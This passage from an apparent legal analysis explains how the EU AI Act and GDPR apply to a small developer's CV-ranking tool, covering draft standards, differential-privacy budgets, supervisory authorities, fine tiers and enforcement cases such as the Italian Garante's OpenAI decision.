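| State-of-the-art (Article 4a AI Act) | Are better proven measures available? | Not mentioned | Progress in the field |
| Strictly necessary (Article 4a AI Act) | Could less data, or other data, do the job? | Not mentioned | Better substitutes for real data |

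### Which standards and certificates carry legal weight?

The European standards for high-risk systems should eventually make these words more concrete. Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC is drafting standards on the quality and governance of datasets (prEN 18284), managing bias (prEN 18283) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). All three were unfinished in October 2026.

Even a finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The presumption then covers only the AI Act, not the GDPR.

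A harmonised standard may not cover Article 4a. Under Article 40, harmonised standards for AI systems relate to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. The rule on sensitive data used to be in that section but is now in Article 4a, which is in Chapter I. A standard could now cover Article 4a's conditions only through Article 10(1), which refers to them.

Under Article 42 of the GDPR, an accredited body or an authority can certify processing operations for up to three years. A company can use the certificate as evidence of compliance, and an authority must consider it when setting a fine, but it doesn't reduce the company's responsibility. According to Europrivacy, its criteria became the first European Data Protection Seal in October 2022, and the EDPB has since approved an updated version. The developer could seek certification for its scoring service, but not for the ranking software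 as a product, because the scheme covers processing.

| Document | What it offers | Legal weight in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282, 18283 and 18284 | Requirements for cybersecurity, bias and datasets | None yet; a presumption under the AI Act after publication in the Official Journal |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 27701 | Management systems for AI and for privacy | Voluntary; evidence of good organisation |
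| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Ways to measure data quality for machine learning | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 27559 | A procedure for judging whether data still identify people | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 800-226 | Questions to ask about a claim of differential privacy | None; evidence of the state of the art |
| CNIL recommendations on AI | Advice on legal grounds, security and testing models | Not binding, but the CNIL enforces the GDPR in France |
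| EDPB guidelines | The authorities' common reading of the GDPR | Not binding on courts |
| GDPR certification | Approval of specific processing operations | Evidence of compliance; a factor in fines |

None of the documents in the table sets a general limit on ε. The NIST guidelines are the most useful for judging a vendor's claim, because they tell the buyer to check more than the value of ε, including whether the guarantee covers a whole person or a single record, whether the software implements the mathematics correctly, and who can still see the raw data. The CNIL is working with other French bodies on PANAME, a software library for testing whether a model leaks its training data. A tool like that could help a small developer more than another guideline would.

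### What do published values of ε tell a regulator?

A regulator might look for a norm in what organisations already do, but the published values range widely.

| Release | ε | What the guarantee covers | Odds can grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, Google's language model | 2 | One text sequence | 7 |
| Google's Covid-19 mobility reports | 2.64 | One person's data for one day | 14 |
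| Apple's emoji statistics | 4 | One contribution a day from one device | 55 |
| Israel's register of live births | 9.98 | One birth record | About 22,000 |
| US census file for redrawing electoral districts | 19.61 | One census record | About 330 million |

The third column matters as much as the second. Someone whose movements were in Google's reports for 30 days has a worst-case total ε of about 79, four times the census figure. Apple's ε suggests weaker protection than Google's, but Apple's software adds the noise on the phone, so it also protects users from Apple. The Census Bureau holds everyone's exact answers and protects people only from readers of the published file.

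*How to DP-fy ML*, a 2023 guide written mainly by Google researchers, suggests three tiers for machine learning: strong protection up to ε = 1, reasonable protection up to 10, and little or no formal protection above 10. These tiers describe what practitioners consider achievable, which doesn't show what the law should accept. A regulator that adopted them would partly be letting the industry set its own limit.

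An authority could still make good use of ε by requiring every company to state the total per person over the whole life of the data, along with δ and the method of calculation.

The authority could also test the claim. Leaving δ aside, a membership inference attack can't correctly flag people at more than e^ε times the rate at which it wrongly flags others. Attack B in the earlier example flagged about 55 people who were in the data and 5 who weren't, from groups of equal size. That ratio of 11 implies a true ε of at least about 2.4 (the natural logarithm of 11). At ε = 1, the attack should have found at most about 14 people who were in the data. Chance has a large effect on a count as small as five, so the authority would have to repeat the test with more people. The test can disprove a guarantee but can't prove it, because a better attack might find more people.

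### Should the law set a number?

One argument for a threshold is that a firm with a dozen staff can meet a clear limit but can't easily predict how an authority will weigh six factors. A threshold would also make it harder to reassure people falsely, since "differentially private" currently describes products at both ε = 0.5 and ε = 50. Authorities could check compliance more cheaply, too.

Neighbouring fields have numerical rules. The US health privacy rule treats data as de-identified if the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier and doesn't know of a way to identify anyone from the rest. The European Medicines Agency recommends a maximum re-identification probability of 0.09 for published clinical reports, which corresponds to making each patient indistinguishable from about ten others. The AI Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training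 took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the provider may contest this.

Those who prefer to judge each case can point to the table above. The same ε gives very different protection depending on how many records a person has, who holds the raw data and what an attacker already knows, and being found in a dataset harms some people far more than others. Fixed lists can also miss details that identify unusual people. Almost the only item on the US list that would remove the career of the nurse who became a forester is a catch-all for unique characteristics. A company that could easily achieve ε = 1 may also stop at 8 if the limit permits it.

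A strict universal limit could also hurt the people it is meant to protect, since noise costs small groups the most accuracy.

Some of these objections apply only to a badly designed threshold. The law could set the limit per person rather than per record, choose different values for different uses, and require a review every two years. It could also make the threshold a presumption that an authority may rebut, like the one for general-purpose models. This would give the company some certainty and still allow the nurse to complain.

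A threshold for ε would still allow unequal harm to small groups, so a threshold for attack results may work better. A rule could require that no attack in a published test suite identify members of the training data with more than a stated confidence, including among the most unusual records. Developers could then choose their own technique, but the rule would protect people only against the attacks in the suite, so an authority would have to keep updating the suite.

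A true safe harbour would require legislation, because courts must still examine the facts of each case even when authorities have issued guidance. The Commission's proposed GDPR amendments, which are not law, contain a limited version, under which the Commission could specify criteria for deciding when pseudonymised data are no longer personal for certain recipients.

### Who supervises what?

Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. If a company operates in several Member States, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead and coordinates with the others, under a system called the one-stop shop. An Austrian developer of the ranking tool would answer mainly to the Austrian authority, even if most of the training data came from Italian applicants.

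Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems. Each Member State chooses its own, although the Act assigns the role to data protection authorities or comparable supervisors for certain uses in policing, migration and justice. These arrangements are still incomplete. In July 2026, Italy's data protection authority issued an opinion on a draft decree about the national authorities' powers under the Act (Garante Privacy, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna*, 2026).

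A market surveillance authority can demand full access to a provider's training, validation and testing data. A developer that used federated learning never had the training data, so it would need contracts requiring its client firms to give inspectors access to their servers.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the amended Article 75, it also has exclusive competence over AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, and over many systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a language model company sold its own CV-ranking product, the AI Office would supervise it. If our developer built the same product on that company's model, a national authority would supervise it. The employer would normally answer to the national authority in both cases.

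The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to keep data and explain its system, and accept binding commitments from a company instead of finding it non-compliant. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

Article 77 connects the AI Act's supervisors with equality bodies, data protection authorities and other bodies that protect fundamental rights. The 2024 text let these bodies request a company's documentation directly. Under the EU's amending regulation, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must provide the documents without undue delay and obtain them from the company if necessary. The change matters little to data protection authorities because they keep their own investigative powers under the GDPR. An equality body without such powers now depends on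 how quickly the market surveillance authority responds. If the documents don't settle whether a high-risk system discriminates, the equality body can still ask for a technical test.

### How do the fines compare?

For large companies, the maximum fine under both laws is the higher of a fixed amount and a share of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the AI Act uses the lower of the two, while the GDPR still uses the higher. The table applies these rules to a small developer with a turnover of €40 million and a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

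| Breach | Maximum | Small developer | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €2.8 million | €700 million |
| AI Act: listed duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | €1.2 million | €300 million |
| AI Act: misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €0.4 million | €100 million |
| GDPR: principles, legal grounds, sensitive data, people's rights | €20 million or 4% | €20 million | €400 million |
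| GDPR: design, security, records, impact assessment | €10 million or 2% | €10 million | €200 million |

The small developer's maximum fine is thus almost 17 times higher under the GDPR than for most breaches of the AI Act. Authorities are unlikely to impose a fine close to the GDPR maximum, since fines must be proportionate. Still, judging by these maximums, a small company should probably worry about the GDPR first. Since July 2026, the lower maximum under the AI Act has also applied to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

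Failing to use a suitable privacy technique normally falls in the GDPR's lower tier of fines, which covers breaches of Articles 25 and 32. The authority can apply the higher tier if it shows that the failure also breached a principle in Article 5, such as data minimisation or confidentiality.

An order to stop processing data or delete a model may cost an AI company more than a fine. In September 2026, the EDPB adopted guidelines on how authorities should use fines in relation to these other corrective powers. Under the AI Act, an authority can have a system withdrawn from the market, and it must consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct when setting its own.

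### Can an authority fine a breach of Article 4a?

If the developer tests its tool with data on applicants' ethnic origin and keeps that data for three years after correcting the bias, it breaks the deletion condition in Article 4a. The permission then no longer covers the storage, so the developer fairly clearly also breaches Article 9 GDPR and faces the higher tier of fines, unless another exception applies, such as explicit consent.

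Under the AI Act the answer depends on who broke the rule. Article 99(4), which sets the €15 million or 3% maximum, lists the articles it covers, and Article 4a isn't among them. For providers of high-risk systems there is an indirect route:

1. Article 99(4) covers the duties of providers in Article 16.
2. Article 16 requires their systems to meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2.
3. Article 10(1), which is in that section, requires datasets to meet the criteria in Article 4a(1).

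The developer could object that the third step concerns the quality of data and that a late deletion doesn't make a dataset worse. It could add that a fine needs a clear legal basis, and that Parliament and Council extended the list in Article 99(4) in 2026 without including Article 4a. The reply is that Parliament and Council deliberately wrote Article 4a(1) into Article 10(1), and that this addition would have little effect if it didn't bind providers. The reply seems stronger, but the old text was clearer because the rule was in Article 10(5) and the third step was unnecessary.

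This route opens only in December 2027, and it doesn't exist for deployers or for providers of other systems. For them, penalties depend on national law, because Article 99(1) requires Member States to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. Companies under the AI Office don't face this gap, because Article 75c(4) lets the Office fine a breach of any applicable provision, listed or not.

| Who breaks the conditions | Fine under the AI Act |
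|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system under national supervision | Probably, through Articles 16 and 10(1), from December 2027 |
| Deployer, or provider of another system, under national supervision | Only if national law provides for it |
| Company under the AI Office's supervision | Yes, under Article 75c(4) |

Two employers that make the same mistake with the same kind of data could therefore face different penalties in different Member States. The GDPR largely removes this difference, because its fines apply in every Member State.

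### What have authorities and courts decided?

The best-known case began on 20 March 2023, when ChatGPT suffered a data breach. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It lifted the ban in April on conditions that included a public information campaign. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had:

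- not shown that it had identified a legal ground for training its models before it began;
- given people inadequate information;
- not notified the Garante of the breach;
- had no system for checking users' ages;
- not carried out the earlier information campaign.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the whole amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision, only because the Garante was the wrong authority. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act. But on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment.

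The Garante argued that the one-stop shop covered only continuing infringements, which it had sent to Ireland, and that it could still punish infringements that were complete before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already taken a final decision. The opinion says the question arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, which the court read as a description of what usually happens rather than a limit on the rule.

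*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, notes that other national authorities had passed their files to Ireland and only the Garante went ahead. The firm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged infringements, which the court didn't examine. A clear advantage of the ruling is that a company deals with one authority at a time. But it also lets a company change its supervisor after an investigation has started by setting up a subsidiary, and the court based that result mainly on a non-binding opinion.

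The annulment doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained lawfully, but it leaves companies with one fewer decision to learn from. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written before the court published its reasons, called the fine the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the launch period of generative AI. It adds that in the same month a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine for targeted advertising because the regulator hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality. The court largely upheld the findings of infringement.

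Authorities have acted more often than that suggests if other kinds of AI and informal pressure count too.

| Company | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foodinho | Algorithms that managed delivery riders | €2.6 million fine in Italy, 2021 |
| Budapest Bank | AI that analysed emotions in customers' calls | Fine of 250 million forints in Hungary, 2022 |
| Meta | Training on public posts | Paused for almost a year from June 2024 after talks with the Irish authority |
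| X | Training the Grok chatbot on users' posts | Agreed in 2024 to end the processing after the Irish authority went to court |
| DeepSeek | Chatbot service | Ban in Italy, 2025 |
| Luka | The companion chatbot Replika | €5 million fine in Italy, 2025 |

*Osservatorio* (2026), an Italian law journal's digest, also records a GDPR breach involving a Slack and Teams add-on that detected workers' emotions and stress. Cases about riders and employees are closer to the ranking tool than cases about chatbots are. The authorities in these cases mostly dealt with failures they could establish without testing a model, such as a missing legal ground or poor information. No case in the table produced a ruling on how much differential privacy is enough.

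The informal results may be more useful to developers. Cross-Border Data Forum describes how Meta resumed training in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier objection procedure, de-identified data and output filters. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers the Irish authority's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, including its observations on legal grounds, data minimisation and the right to object. But a negotiated result shows what one authority accepted from one company and doesn't bind a court or anyone else.

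### The joint guidelines on the two laws

In December 2024, the EDPB called for a clearer account of how the GDPR and the AI Act interact (*AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, conference slides). The joint guidelines it is writing with the Commission have been expected soon for a year. *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the head of the EDPS expected them in early 2026. *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that an EU official had promised a consultation draft in the coming months, without waiting for the amendments to the two laws. By June, according to Roccia, a draft "could come soon" and a final version was possible by the end of the year. No draft had appeared by early December 2026.

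The guidelines should contain concrete examples and may let an organisation combine its data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments in one document. Nothing in the announced plans suggests that the guidelines will set numerical limits.

The joint guidelines will probably come too late for the first round of compliance work. The EDPB needed just over a year to finalise its guidelines on the Digital Services Act. At that pace, a joint draft published in January 2027 would become final in early 2028, after the high-risk duties for recruitment tools have started.
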